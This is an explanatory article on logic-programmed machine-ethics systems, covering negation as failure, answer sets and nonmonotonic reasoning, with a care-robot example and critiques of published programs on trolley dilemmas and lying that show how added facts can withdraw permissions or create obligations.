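# How new facts overturn permissions in logic-programmed ethics systems

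## What does a logic-programmed ethics system compute?

A logic-programmed ethics system is a computer program that combines a description of a situation with general rules written in a formal logic to derive whether an action is permitted, forbidden or obligatory. Such systems belong to machine ethics, the field that tries to build machines that can work out which action is ethically right. Many researchers in the field have used Prolog, a logic programming language from the 1970s, or answer set programming, a later relative of Prolog (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, 2020).

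### Facts, rules and queries

A logic program is a list of rules. Each rule has a head, which is its conclusion, and a body, which lists the conditions for that conclusion. A rule with an empty body is a fact: a statement given to the program as true. In the usual notation ":-" stands for "if", a comma for "and", and a capital letter for a variable. Here is a toy program for a household robot:

```
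action(water_plants).
action(read_diary).
invades_privacy(read_diary).

forbidden(X) :- invades_privacy(X).
permitted(X) :- action(X), not forbidden(X).
```

The three facts describe the case, and the two rules contain all of the program's ethics. One rule forbids whatever invades privacy, and the other permits any action that the program cannot show to be forbidden.

A user queries the program, for instance with `permitted(water_plants)`. Only the last rule has a matching head, so the query succeeds if both conditions in that rule's body hold. The first, `action(water_plants)`, is a fact. To test the second, `not forbidden(water_plants)`, the system tries to derive `forbidden(water_plants)`. This fails because it requires `invades_privacy(water_plants)`, which no fact or rule supplies. The "not" condition therefore holds, and the verdict is "permitted". For `read_diary`, the system can derive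 `forbidden(read_diary)`, so the query `permitted(read_diary)` fails.

Nothing in the program states that watering plants is harmless. The permission rests entirely on a failed search for a prohibition.

Prolog works backwards from a query, as just described. Answer set programming usually uses a two-stage process, which Lierler (2024) describes in *Historical Review of Variants of Informal Semantics for Logic Programs*. A "grounder" replaces the variables with the names of particular things, and a "solver" then computes whole sets of conclusions at once. The difference hardly matters for simple programs. According to Dyoub and colleagues, a program is the same in both languages if it has no constraints (rules with an empty head, which rule out combinations of statements) and no circular dependence through "not".

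### Two negations at a railway crossing

The "not" in the robot's last rule is negation as failure, which means "not p" holds when the program cannot derive p. Prolog had it by 1975, and Denecker, Truszczynski and Vennekens (2017), in *About negation-as-failure and the informal semantics of Logic Programming*, recall that it was at first an embarrassment. It gave useful answers, but the accepted theory of what programs meant did not justify them, because a program that lists some truths does not imply that everything else is false.

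Strong negation, written "-p", demands more. It holds only when the falsity of p is itself stated or derived. The stock illustration of the difference comes from John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. A bus may cross the railway tracks if no train is approaching. A programmer can write that permission in two ways:

```
cross :- not train.      % the permissive rule
cross :- -train.         % the cautious rule
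```

Under the permissive rule, the bus may cross if the program cannot derive that a train is coming. Under the cautious rule, it may cross only if the program has established that no train is coming. *Modeling and Reasoning in Event Calculus using Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming* (2021) describes the difference in terms of sensors. The cautious rule requires a signal that the track is clear within some safety range, while the permissive rule requires only that no report of a train has arrived. The two rules give the same answer whenever the sensor reports something.

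| What the sensor reports | `cross :- not train` | `cross :- -train` |
|---|---|---|
| A train is coming (`train`) | no permission | no permission |
| The track is clear (`-train`) | cross | cross |
| Nothing | cross | no permission |

The two rules differ in the last row, where the program contains nothing about p either way. In that case "not p" is true and "-p" is false, as Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*. A dead sensor therefore opens the crossing under the permissive rule but keeps it closed under the cautious one. Alferes, Pereira and Przymusinski, in *Strong and Explicit Negation in Non-Monotonic Reasoning and Logic Programming*, similarly object that the permissive rule lets a human driver who never looked drive across. Aguado, Cabalar and colleagues (2019) call the cautious encoding the safer one in *Revisiting Explicit Negation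 in Answer Set Programming*.

Requiring proof that no train is coming is safer at a railway crossing, but negation as failure is not always reckless. Alferes and colleagues also consider a criminal charge. A rule that acquits the accused when the program cannot derive guilt expresses the presumption of innocence, while a rule that requires proof of innocence shifts the burden to the accused. But a rule that declares people guilty whenever the program cannot derive their innocence also uses negation as failure, and it is deeply unjust. Whether negation as failure is acceptable depends on whether the conclusion the program reaches without information is defensible.

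A program can also treat silence as a case of its own. *On Strong and Default Negation in Logic Program Updates* (2014) uses a three-rule version of the crossing: cross if `-train` holds, wait if `train` holds, and listen if neither does. In the notation used here, the added rule is

```
listen :- not train, not -train.
```

This third rule has no equivalent in classical logic, where every statement is either true or false, so "there is a train or there is no train" holds before anyone has looked. That law does not hold for strong negation. A program may contain neither `train` nor `-train`, and a rule can apply exactly when both are missing.

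### The closed-world assumption

Sometimes the list of positive facts is complete, so anything missing from it is false. If a signal box records every train that enters a line, a train missing from the record is not on the line. Under the closed-world assumption, whatever is not stated or derivable is false. The computer scientist Raymond Reiter formulated this assumption in the 1970s for databases, where it is often harmless. For example, a flight that the timetable does not list does not run.

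In a language with both negations, a programmer can adopt the assumption for one kind of statement and not for another. Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz, who introduced strong negation into these programs, gave the rule for it, which Lierler reproduces:

```
-train :- not train.
```

With this line in the program, `not train` and `-train` become interchangeable in the conditions of other rules. The cautious crossing rule then behaves like the permissive one, and the program again permits crossing when the sensor reports nothing. A reader therefore cannot tell how careful a program is from the rule `cross :- -train` without checking how the program establishes `-train`.

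A program can also take a middle position and count absence of evidence only under a condition that makes the absence informative. In an example from *A Parameterised Hierarchy of Argumentation Semantics for Extended Logic Programming*, the program derives `-train` when it has no evidence of a train and the driver is wearing glasses, because a driver who can see would have seen the train. Much of the practical work in writing such a program is presumably finding the right condition for each predicate.

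Denecker and colleagues describe two readings of "not train". On the first, it means that the agent knows of no train coming. On the second, the program completely defines when there is a train, and "not train" means that there is none on the track. The mathematics does not settle which reading is right, so two programmers can run the same program, get the same output, and disagree about what it means. In an ethics program, "permitted" may therefore mean that the action is all right, or only that the agent knows of nothing against it.

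### Answer sets

In the robot example, it was easy to see what follows because the program could settle `forbidden` before it came to `permitted`. When many rules contain "not" and the conclusions of some are conditions of others, it is less clear which failures to derive a conclusion the program may rely on. Answer sets, also called stable models, make this precise. Informally, an answer set is a set of conclusions that a program supports when it assumes that anything outside the set is absent. Gelfond and Lifschitz, who published the definition in 1988, described these sets as "possible sets of beliefs that a rational agent might hold", with the program as the agent's premises.

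The formal definition is a test for a guess. Take any set of statements X and do the following.

1. Delete every rule whose body contains "not c" for some c in X. If X is right, those conditions fail and the rules are useless.
2. Remove the "not" conditions from the rules that remain. If X is right, those conditions hold and add nothing.
3. What is left, called the reduct, contains no "not" at all. Collect everything that follows from it, and nothing else.
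4. If the result is exactly X, then X is an answer set.

Consider a two-rule program in which a whistle is evidence of a train:

```
cross :- not train.
train :- whistle.
```

If we guess X = {cross}, we delete neither rule, because `train` is not in X. Removing "not train" from the permissive rule leaves the fact `cross` and the rule `train :- whistle`. `cross` follows from these, but `train` does not, because there is no whistle. The result is {cross}, the same as the guess, so {cross} is an answer set.

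The guess {train} fails. The test deletes the crossing rule, because the rule contains "not train" and `train` is in the guess. Only `train :- whistle` remains, and nothing follows from it, so the result is the empty set and `train` has no support. The guess {cross, train} fails in the same way. The empty guess fails because its reduct contains `cross` as a fact, which the guess omits. Any guess containing `whistle` fails because nothing in the program yields `whistle`. So {cross} is the only answer set.

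Once the program includes the fact `whistle`, the guess {cross, whistle} fails the test because the reduct also yields `train`. The guess {whistle, train} passes because the test deletes the crossing rule and the remaining program yields exactly `whistle` and `train`. Crossing is therefore no longer permitted.

Answer set systems need no new mechanism for strong negation. Aguado and colleagues note that these systems normally treat `-train` as a separate statement and add a constraint that `train` and `-train` may not both be true. But strong negation changes how one reads an answer set. If a program has only negation as failure, a statement missing from the answer set counts as false. When a program has both negations, a query about `p` gets the answer "yes" if `p` is in the answer set, "no" if `-p` is, and "unknown" if neither is. Lierler traces this three-way answer to Gelfond and Lifschitz's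 1991 paper.

Not every program has exactly one answer set. These two rules have two:

```
cross :- not wait.
wait :- not cross.
```

If `wait` is assumed absent, `cross` follows and blocks `wait`, and the reverse happens if `cross` is assumed absent. Both {cross} and {wait} are therefore answer sets. A sceptical conclusion is one that belongs to every answer set of a program, so neither `cross` nor `wait` is one here. A program containing only the rule `p :- not p` has no answer set, because the rule produces `p` if `p` is absent, but no longer supports `p` once it is present.

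### Monotonic and nonmonotonic inference

The whistle made a conclusion disappear, and no true statement had to become false for that to happen. In classical logic this is impossible. An inference relation is monotonic if additional premises never remove a conclusion. In symbols, where Γ and Δ are sets of premises, L is a conclusion and "⊢" means that what stands on its right follows from what stands on its left:

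If Γ ⊢ L, then Γ ∪ Δ ⊢ L.

A theorem proved from five axioms remains a theorem when someone adds a sixth. Inference that lacks this property is nonmonotonic. Inference in logic programs can be nonmonotonic because a new fact or rule may make some statement A derivable. "Not A" then stops holding, and every conclusion that depended on "not A" loses that support.

Adding facts to a program without "not" can only add conclusions. The cautious rule `cross :- -train`, taken alone, is an example. Once `-train` is among the facts, no further fact removes the permission to cross except `train`, which contradicts `-train` and leaves the program with no consistent answer set.

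### Weak and strong permission

The word "permitted" is ambiguous, much as negation is. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) describes two senses long distinguished in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. An action is weakly permitted when no obligation to refrain from it can be derived, and strongly permitted when a norm explicitly permits it.

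Someone strolling down an ordinary street has a weak permission to do so: no rule says they may, and none says they may not. A building site with the sign "No admittance. Authorised personnel only" is another matter. The sign forbids entry in general and expressly permits it to some, so an authorised engineer who walks in has a strong permission, one that makes an exception to a prohibition. As rules, the two look like this:

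```
permitted(X) :- action(X), not forbidden(X).     % weak
permitted(enter_site) :- authorised.             % strong
```

The last rule of the household robot's program expresses weak permission, which is negation as failure applied to prohibitions. *Weak Permission is not Well-Founded, Grounded and Stable* (Governatori, 2024) defines it as the failure to conclude the opposite obligation. When obligations conflict, what counts as failure depends on which of several rival semantics one adopts.

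Strong permission does not require strong negation. For example, the highway code norm "buses may cross when no train has been reported" is a strong permission because it is explicit, but it applies only until a train is reported. Weak permission always depends on the program failing to derive something, and strong permission can depend on this too.

### Why builders of ethics programs chose this formalism

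Researchers chose logic programming for ethics because they took moral rules to be defaults, which hold normally but tolerate exceptions, as "birds fly" does for penguins. Ganascia (2007), in *Ethical System Formalization using Non-Monotonic Logics*, gives the example of someone in occupied France who is hiding a friend when the militia asks where the friend is. In classical logic, an unqualified ban on lying contradicts a permission to lie in this case. With negation as failure, the ban can apply unless the program derives an exception, so lying is permitted here and still banned everywhere else. Dyoub and colleagues give the same reason, and add that people can read logical rules and follow how the program reached a verdict. They go a little too far in calling it common understanding that ethical rules are defaults, since Ganascia points out that philosophers disagree, and Kant held that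 one must tell the truth even to the murderer at the door. The formalism can also express duties without exceptions, using rules with no "not" in them, and Ganascia encodes Kant's position in answer set programming as well. More recently, *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) proposes an architecture for AI agents that builds on a related formalism, John Horty's version of default logic, on the ground that a stronger consideration can override a moral reason without eliminating it.

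## How can one new fact withdraw a permission or create an obligation?

Consider a care robot that has to decide whether to give a patient a certain drug. Its program has three rules:

```
forbidden  :- allergic, not desensitised.
permitted  :- requested, not forbidden.
must_alert :- requested, not permitted.
```

The first rule forbids giving the drug to an allergic patient, unless the patient has had desensitisation, a treatment that makes the body tolerate the drug. The second permits giving the drug on request if the program cannot derive that giving it is forbidden. The third creates a duty to call a nurse when the patient asks for the drug and the program cannot derive permission to give it.

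### The same rules with three sets of facts

Suppose the only fact is `requested`. The program cannot derive `forbidden`, because the rule for `forbidden` requires `allergic`. So "not forbidden" holds, `permitted` follows, and `permitted` blocks the duty to alert. The answer set is {requested, permitted}.

To form the reduct, the test deletes the third rule, because the guess contains `permitted`, and strips the "not" conditions from the other two. This leaves `forbidden :- allergic` and `permitted :- requested`. Together with the fact, these rules yield exactly `requested` and `permitted`, which matches the guess.

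A more cautious guess, {requested, must_alert}, fails the test. Its reduct keeps all three rules without their "not" conditions and also yields `permitted`, which the guess omits. The program therefore cannot call the nurse just to be safe.

When someone enters `allergic` into the patient's record, the program derives `forbidden` and can no longer derive the permission. Because the permission is gone, the program derives a duty to alert. If someone then enters `desensitised`, `forbidden` no longer follows, so the permission returns and the duty to alert disappears.

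| Facts | Rules left in the reduct | Answer set |
|---|---|---|
| `requested` | `forbidden :- allergic`; `permitted :- requested` | {requested, **permitted**} |
| `requested`, `allergic` | `forbidden :- allergic`; `must_alert :- requested` | {requested, allergic, forbidden, **must_alert**} |
| `requested`, `allergic`, `desensitised` | `permitted :- requested` | {requested, allergic, desensitised, **permitted**} |

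Every row uses the same rules. Each row keeps the facts from the row above and adds to them, so the patient in the last row is still allergic.

The order in which the facts arrive does not affect the final verdict, but it does affect the intermediate ones. If `desensitised` had come before `allergic`, the permission would never have disappeared.

### An exception to an exception

An exception to an exception restores a permission only if no other prohibition applies. The fact `desensitised` restores permission to give the drug only by disabling the prohibition, which works here because no other rule in the program forbids the drug. If the program also contained the rule `forbidden :- dose_given_today` and the fact `dose_given_today`, the drug would remain forbidden even with `desensitised` present.

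Exceptions can go deeper. Suppose the effect of desensitisation can wear off, and the programmer replaces the fact `desensitised` with a rule:

```
desensitised :- treated, not lapsed.
```

For an allergic patient who has asked for the drug, adding the fact `treated` restores the permission, and then adding `lapsed` removes it again. Each further layer of exceptions reverses the effect again.

### Counting negations

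We can determine the direction of these effects from the rules without computing any answer set. The rules form a graph with an arrow from each condition of a rule to the rule's head, and an arrow is marked if its condition follows "not". If no cycle contains a marked arrow, the program is stratified. Apt and Bol (1994) report in their survey *Logic Programming and Negation* that every stratified program has exactly one answer set. A new fact adds no arrows, so the enlarged program also has exactly one answer set, and the fact's effect on the verdict is well defined.

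To answer that question, follow every path of arrows from the fact to the verdict and count the marked arrows on each path.

| New fact | Negations on the way to `permitted` | Negations on the way to `must_alert` |
|---|---|---|
| `allergic` | 1 | 2 |
| `desensitised` | 2 | 3 |
| `requested` | 0 | 0 on one path, 1 on the other |

If every path from a fact to a verdict has an even number of negations, adding the fact can support the verdict but never remove it. If the number is always odd, the reverse holds. So adding `allergic` can only remove the permission and support the alert, while adding `desensitised` can only do the opposite.

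Counting negations works because a rule that requires "not p" can stop applying when p is added and start applying when p is removed. If every path from a fact f to a verdict v has an even number of negations, adding f cannot remove v. Each statement on those paths can be labelled plus if an even number of negations separates it from f, and minus if the number is odd. No statement gets both labels, because v would then have an odd path too. The answer set can be computed with and without f, starting from the statements that depend on no others. In a rule for a plus statement, every condition that f affects is either a plus statement or the negation of a minus statement. So if adding f has so far only added plus statements and removed minus statements, every such rule that applied without f still applies with it. By the same reasoning, adding f cannot make a rule for a minus statement start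 to apply. Since v is a plus statement, it remains in the answer set if it was there without f.

The count gives the direction of any effect but does not guarantee one. For a patient with no recorded allergy, adding `desensitised` changes nothing, because there is no prohibition to disable.

When a fact has both kinds of path to a verdict, the count settles nothing. Suppose the drug lowers fever, which makes it useful but may hide an infection in a patient on chemotherapy. The programmer adds two rules:

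```
permitted :- fever, not forbidden.
forbidden :- fever, chemotherapy.
```

Two paths now lead from `fever` to `permitted`, a path with no negation and a path through `forbidden` with one negation. Adding `fever` creates a permission if the patient has no other entries in the record, but withdraws one if the patient is on chemotherapy and has already asked for the drug.

However, mixed paths do not always let a new fact both create and cancel a conclusion. In the original program, `requested` has both kinds of path to `must_alert`, but adding it can never cancel an alert because the alert rule requires a request. The count depends only on which statements appear in which rules, so a closer reading can find guarantees that the count does not show.

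Maher (2021), in *On Signings and the Well-Founded Semantics*, describes a test for a whole program that takes time proportional to the program's size. Start anywhere, assign a plus, and pass the sign along the arrows in both directions, flipping it at each "not". The test fails if some statement would need both signs. The care robot's program fails because of `requested`. But Maher also allows part of a program to stay unsigned, as long as nothing in that part depends on anything outside it. With `requested` set aside, the rest divides into two camps:

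- `permitted` and `desensitised`
- `forbidden`, `allergic` and `must_alert`

If the request stays the same, a new fact from one camp can add conclusions only to that camp and remove them only from the other.

A designer can turn this into a requirement. In *Restricted Monotonicity*, Lifschitz (1993) argued that for some parameters of some problems, extra assumptions should only add conclusions, and that programmers should check that their solutions behave this way. For the care robot, a sensible requirement might be that no newly discovered allergy can cancel a duty to call the nurse. The even count from `allergic` to `must_alert` proves that the program meets this requirement. The count also shows that `desensitised` is the only fact that can cancel that duty, so a hospital would presumably want good evidence before anyone enters it.

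### Storing a verdict as a fact

A new fact can withdraw a conclusion the program has derived, but not another fact, because a fact has no conditions that could fail. If the robot's software stores verdicts as facts to save time, a new fact therefore cannot withdraw them.

Suppose the software computes `permitted` for the first patient and writes it back into the program as a fact. At that moment, the program's answer sets stay the same, so a tester comparing them before and after would find no difference. Turner proved this in *Order-Consistent Programs are Cautiously Monotonic* for a class of programs that includes all stratified ones.

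When `allergic` is then added, the program derives `forbidden` but keeps the stored `permitted`. The answer set becomes {requested, permitted, allergic, forbidden}, so the drug is both permitted and forbidden. The stored `permitted` also blocks the duty to alert, which was meant for this case but is derived only when there is no permission.

In programs with cycles through "not", storing a conclusion can do damage at once. Turner gives a three-rule example due to Jürgen Dix, which in the robot's terms could read:

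```
give     :- not withhold.
withhold :- logged, not give.
logged   :- give.
```

The program's only answer set is {give, logged}. Adding `logged` as a fact, even though the program already derives it, produces a second answer set, {withhold, logged}. `give` no longer holds in every answer set, so it is no longer a sceptical conclusion.

### Prohibitions written as constraints

So far the prohibition has been a rule with `forbidden` as its head. Many programmers write it as a constraint instead, a rule with an empty head. Here is a version of the care robot in which two rules generate the options and a constraint removes the bad one:

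```
give     :- requested, not withhold.
withhold :- requested, not give.
:- give, allergic, not desensitised.
```

With `requested` alone, there are two answer sets, one for each option. In this design, giving the drug is permitted if `give` belongs to at least one answer set. Adding `allergic` places that fact in both answer sets, and the constraint then deletes the one containing `give`. This withdraws the permission without the program deriving a prohibition. `withhold` now belongs to every remaining answer set, which makes it a sceptical conclusion. Adding `desensitised` restores the answer set containing `give`.

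This gives the same reversals as the original program, but without deriving `forbidden`. As Gupta and colleagues point out, constraints only check conditions and cannot derive conclusions. A rule such as `must_alert :- forbidden` would therefore never apply here.

A constraint may also delete every answer set. Suppose a doctor can order the drug, and the programmer adds a second constraint that makes obeying the order compulsory:

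```
:- ordered, not give.
```

| Facts | Answer sets, leaving out the facts |
|---|---|
| `requested` | {give} and {withhold} |
| `requested`, `allergic` | {withhold} |
| `requested`, `allergic`, `ordered` | none |
| `requested`, `allergic`, `ordered`, `desensitised` | {give} |

In the third row, the allergy rules out giving the drug and the order rules out withholding it. In the fourth row, one more fact resolves this conflict and makes giving the drug obligatory.

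Counting negations does not predict these effects, because a constraint is itself a cycle through "not". As Eiter, Ianni and Krennwallner show in *Answer Set Programming A Primer* (2009), a constraint is equivalent to what they call a "killing clause", a rule whose head also stands behind "not" in its own body:

```
bad :- give, allergic, not desensitised, not bad.
```

If the first three conditions hold and nothing else supports `bad`, this rule behaves like `p :- not p` and leaves no answer set. A program with such a rule is not stratified and is not guaranteed to have an answer set. Deciding whether one exists is NP-complete in general but takes linear time for stratified programs.

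### Why "no answer set" does not mean "forbidden"

An empty result shows that the facts, rules and constraints cannot all hold together. It does not establish whether the robot should give the drug or withhold it. In the third row of the last table, the program found no acceptable way to do either.

A program may have no answer set for a reason unrelated to the drug. Apt and Bol observe that adding the rule `p :- not p` to a stratified program that never mentions p leaves it with no answer set. A careless rule about the laundry schedule could therefore remove every verdict about medication, and the output would look the same as if an allergy conflicted with a doctor's order.

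Standard definitions make this more dangerous. Turner counts every statement as a consequence of a program with no answer sets, because every statement trivially belongs to all of them. A robot that gives the drug whenever `permitted` is a sceptical conclusion would then give it, unless its software first checked that an answer set exists. A sound test for a prohibition in the constraint version checks that at least one answer set exists and that none contains `give`.

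Constraints also fail when somebody has already broken the norm. Suppose a visitor gives the allergic patient the drug, and the robot records `give` as a fact. Every candidate answer set now contains `give`, so the constraint eliminates them all. The program then cannot derive what to do next, just when the patient most needs help. According to Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023) in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, the main difference between norms and other constraints is that norms typically allow for violation.

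Gupta and colleagues respond by having the programmer add a condition to each such constraint, such as `not already_given`. Once `already_given` is among the facts, the constraint no longer applies and the program has an answer set again. But this method treats overrides and violations alike, dropping the norm in both cases. In one of their examples, the program drops a ban on eating with the fingers when someone serves asparagus. This is an override, because the ban gives way to a more specific norm and nobody does anything wrong. In another, the program drops a man's duty to help his neighbours when he does not go, although the duty is still in force and he has violated it.

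Hatschka and colleagues use weak constraints instead. A weak constraint adds a penalty to an answer set rather than deleting it, and the solver keeps the answer sets with the lowest total, giving priority to penalties at higher levels. This can settle conflicts like the one between the allergy and the order. In one of their examples, a parent has promised to meet a friend for dinner, but the parent's child has an emergency. The duty to help the child has a higher level than the promise, so when the emergency is among the facts, the only remaining answer set contains the obligation to help.

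Weak constraints can also express a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies because another obligation has been violated. In another example from Hatschka and colleagues, a cottage must have no fence, but if it has one, the fence must be white. A cottage by the sea may have a fence. Adding the fact that there is a fence creates an obligation for it to be white. Adding the fact that the cottage is by the sea removes that obligation, because the original ban no longer applies. Hatschka and colleagues warn against encoding the rule about white fences as an exception, "there may be a fence if it is white", because that partly loses the original ban. Under that ban, a white fence is better than one of another colour but still undesirable.

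Even here the broken norm is hard to see in the result. Their encoding rejects any answer set in which an agent does something the same answer set lists as forbidden, so the violation shows up only as a penalty. The original care robot has no such difficulty, because its prohibition is an ordinary conclusion that can stand beside the act it forbids. A programmer can add one rule:

```
must_call_doctor :- given, forbidden.
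```

With the facts `requested`, `allergic` and `given`, the program still has an answer set, which contains `forbidden`, `must_alert` and `must_call_doctor`. The prohibition therefore stays in force, and violating it creates a new duty. Adding the fact `desensitised` removes all three conclusions.

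## What have published machine-ethics programs done when the case changed?

The care robot is an invented example in which each new fact leaves the rules and earlier facts unchanged. Changes to the cases in published programs sometimes added a fact, but often replaced one or rewrote a rule. Replacing a premise can change the conclusions of any program, monotonic or not, so only adding a fact tests for the reversals described above.

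### A trolley program from 2015

In the trolley problem, a runaway train is heading for five workmen. The agent can switch it to a side track, where it will kill one person, or push an onlooker off a bridge so that the onlooker's body stops it. Most people accept the switch and reject the push, although both kill one person to save five. *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2015) presents an answer set program that reproduces these judgments.

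The program describes the scene in the event calculus, a way of representing change in logic that dates from 1986. A fluent is a property that can vary over time, such as the train's being on a certain section of track. Events start and end fluents, and most fluents otherwise keep their value. Some events are automatic, which means that they happen without the agent once their preconditions hold. The train rolls on to the next section, for example, or crashes into whoever is standing there. One rule makes a fluent false unless the program derives that it holds:

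```
holds(neg(F), T) :- not holds(F, T).
```

This is the closed-world assumption applied to the whole scene. If nobody has entered a person into the program, the track is clear.

The ethical part encodes the doctrine of double effect, a traditional test for actions with both a good and a bad effect. The action must not be bad in itself, the bad effect must not be the means to the good one, the agent must intend only the good effect, and the good must be at least as weighty as the bad. An event is undesirable if it takes away a right, here the right to stay alive. Under the rule about means, an action is impermissible if it causes one undesirable event that in turn prevents another. Pushing the onlooker is therefore impermissible, because it causes a crash that prevents the crash into the workmen. Throwing the switch leads to a crash into the one person on the side track, but that crash prevents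 nothing, because the switch has already saved the five. Each answer set must contain exactly one of the two actions, and a constraint deletes any answer set whose action is impermissible, so only the one containing the switch remains.

Berreby and colleagues report that throwing the switch becomes impermissible when they swap the numbers, putting five people on the side track and one on the main track. The swap replaces facts, so it does not show what adding a fact would do. It also appears to leave the program without an answer set, because the rule against pushing still applies regardless of the numbers and doing nothing is not among the options.

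### Six more people on the side track

A pure addition would keep every fact and put a further group of six on the side track, next to the one person on section 3:

```
nbPersons(group4, 6).
initially(alive(group4)).
initially(on(group4, side(3))).
```

The switch would now kill seven people to save five. The obvious rule to forbid it is the one for proportionality, but the version that Berreby and colleagues print weighs an undesirable event that the action causes against a desirable event that it causes. No event in this scene is desirable in the program's sense. The good effect is a crash that does not happen. The paper mentions three further rules for cases involving prevention without printing them, and one of them presumably reads:

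```
impermissible(A,T) :- occurs(A,T), consequence(A,E1), prevents(A,E2),
                      undesirable(E1), undesirable(E2),
                      weight(E1,N1), weight(E2,N2), N1 > N2.
```

With this rule the six outweigh the five, so the switch becomes impermissible. But the rule compares one crash with one other crash, without adding up the victims. If the new group had five members, the switch would kill six people to save five, but it would remain permitted because neither crash on the side track would outweigh the crash that the switch prevents.

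The result also depends on where the six stand, because a crash stops the train:

| Position of the six | Deaths if the agent uses the switch | Rule that forbids the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Before the one person | 6 | means to an end, and proportionality |
| Beside the one person | 7 | proportionality |
| Beyond the one person | 1 | means to an end |

The last row is plainly wrong. The train hits the one person and stops, so the six survive and the switch still trades one life for five. But the means-to-an-end rule forbids the switch because hitting the one person now prevents a crash into the six. It would forbid the switch even if the new group had a single member. The definition of prevention is flawed because it ignores that the switch itself put the six in danger.

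The push also remains impermissible in all three positions, so no answer set is left. The added facts remove the permission, but in one position they do so for a bad reason. A tester who checked only the verdict for the six beside the one person would not notice this.

### Verdicts built into the description

Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya had modelled the same dilemmas earlier, and Berreby and colleagues criticise how they did it. In the earlier program for the push, one rule reads, in the notation used here:

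```
end(saveMen, iKill(N)) :- human(X), stopTrain(X), kill(N).
```

The label `iKill` marks an intentional killing, which a constraint rules out. The program for the switch uses `niKill`, which marks an unintentional killing. Berreby and colleagues object that the programmer has already decided the moral question by choosing the label, and has to write a new program for each new case. The objection is largely right, though the program does respond to some facts. For instance, the rule for intentional killing does not apply if the thing on the track is an inanimate object.

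A later system answers part of the criticism. Saptawijaya and Pereira, in *From Logic Programming to Machine Ethics*, describe QUALM, which tests whether a harm is a means by asking what would have happened without it. In their example, an agent can divert a trolley to a side track on which a heavy man is sitting. The track loops back towards the five people, so only the man's body would stop the trolley, but on a foggy day the track looks straight. In simplified form, the rules are:

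```
five_saved :- straight_track, diverted.
five_saved :- looped_track, man_hit, man_heavy.
straight_track :- foggy.
looped_track   :- not foggy.
```

While `foggy` is a fact, the five would be saved even if the trolley did not hit the man, so his death is a side effect and the diversion is permissible under the doctrine of double effect. When the fog lifts, the agent updates the program with `not foggy`. Now the five would die if the trolley missed the man, so his death is a means and the diversion is impermissible.

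This is a clear reversal under the same rules, but the update cancels a stored fact. The opposite reversal requires only adding a fact. Without any fact about fog, the program derives that the track loops, and adding `foggy` makes the diversion permissible. This happens because the rules treat what the agent can see as the layout of the rails, even though fog doesn't change the track.

Next in the story, the agent pushes a heavy cart onto the side track to stop the trolley, then learns that a heavy man is inside the cart. Both facts are real additions to the case, and Saptawijaya and Pereira conclude that the man's death is a means to saving the five. They defend the push by the doctrine of triple effect, which allows acting because a harm will occur but not in order to make it occur. However, their printed rules do not support the conclusion that the man's death is a means, because the cart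 is heavy enough to stop the trolley by itself and the five would be saved even if the trolley did not hit him.

Other examples from the same authors include a jury case and a story about a robot rescuing a princess. In the jury case, the probability that a defendant pushed someone intentionally depends on whether the defendant was running and whether the bridge was slippery. New evidence can move that probability across a threshold of 0.95 and so change the verdict. In the robot story, the updates switch moral rules on and off, while the guards and the robot's chances against them stay the same. The robot first fights a human guard, whom it is likely to defeat. The princess then forbids it to kill humans, and it gives up. Finally, she orders it to save her at any cost, and it fights a giant spider and loses.

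### Changing the values or the facts

*A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2017) made such changes of norms systematic by separating the description of events and causes from theories of what is good and what is right. A programmer can therefore replace one theory without changing the rest. Permission under each theory is weak, meaning that an action is permitted if it is not prohibited.

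The test case is a doctor with three experimental treatments. In one version, good means being helpful, so cures count for a treatment and deaths count against it. In the other, good means respecting the right to life, and an outcome counts as good if the program cannot derive that it violates that right. Patients whose condition stays the same therefore count as a good result. Act utilitarianism permits only the treatment with the highest total.

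| Per 100 patients | Cured | Dead | Unchanged | Total by helpfulness | Total by right to life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 | −5 | **60** |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 | **20** | 40 |

The permitted treatment changes from Gamma to Alpha although nothing about the patients has changed. Berreby and colleagues did not test a new medical fact, but their rules can be applied to one. If doctors learned that the disease is fatal if it persists, and the program also counted an unchanged condition as a violation of the right to life, the right-to-life totals would become −70 for Alpha, −40 for Beta and 0 for Gamma. The program would then withdraw the permission for Alpha and permit Gamma.

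### Programs about lying

Ganascia had compared ethical theories in this way ten years earlier, using his example of the friend hidden from the militia. His first program follows Aristotle and avoids the action with the worst consequences. It ranks both lying and murder as worse than anything else unless it contains a statement to the contrary, so half of its answer sets contain the lie and half the truth. Adding the single statement that a lie is better than a murder removes every answer set in which the agent tells the truth. Lying then becomes a sceptical conclusion, but the added statement is a value judgement, not a new fact about the case.

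His program for the view of Benjamin Constant, who argued against Kant that only some people have a right to the truth, responds to facts about the case. The agent tells the truth unless the questioner does not deserve it, and the questioner does not deserve it if the truth would lead to something worse than a lie. These rules recommend honesty until the fact that the truth leads to murder is added, and then they recommend the lie. The same fact makes no difference in the Kantian program, which checks only whether everyone could adopt a maxim without destroying trust.

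Ganascia and others have since extended this work. Icard, Bourgne and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts*, use Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, in which fascist soldiers ask the prisoner Pablo where his comrade Ramon is hiding. Pablo believes that Ramon is with his family. He first names Madrid, which is false. Then he names the cemetery, where Ramon happens to be, and the soldiers find and kill him. The program judges each lie under several theories, with rules of a familiar shape:

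```
impermissible(A) :- violated(A,P), not exception(A,P).
permissible(A)   :- not impermissible(A).
```

In one variant, Icard and colleagues remove the facts that make the questioner a murderer and leave the rules unchanged. The lie then becomes impermissible under the version of Constant's theory that excuses lies to people who do not deserve the truth. Restoring those facts makes the lie permissible again, so here too adding facts reverses the verdict. A second version of the theory, which excuses a lie if honesty would have worse consequences, permits the lie with or without those facts.

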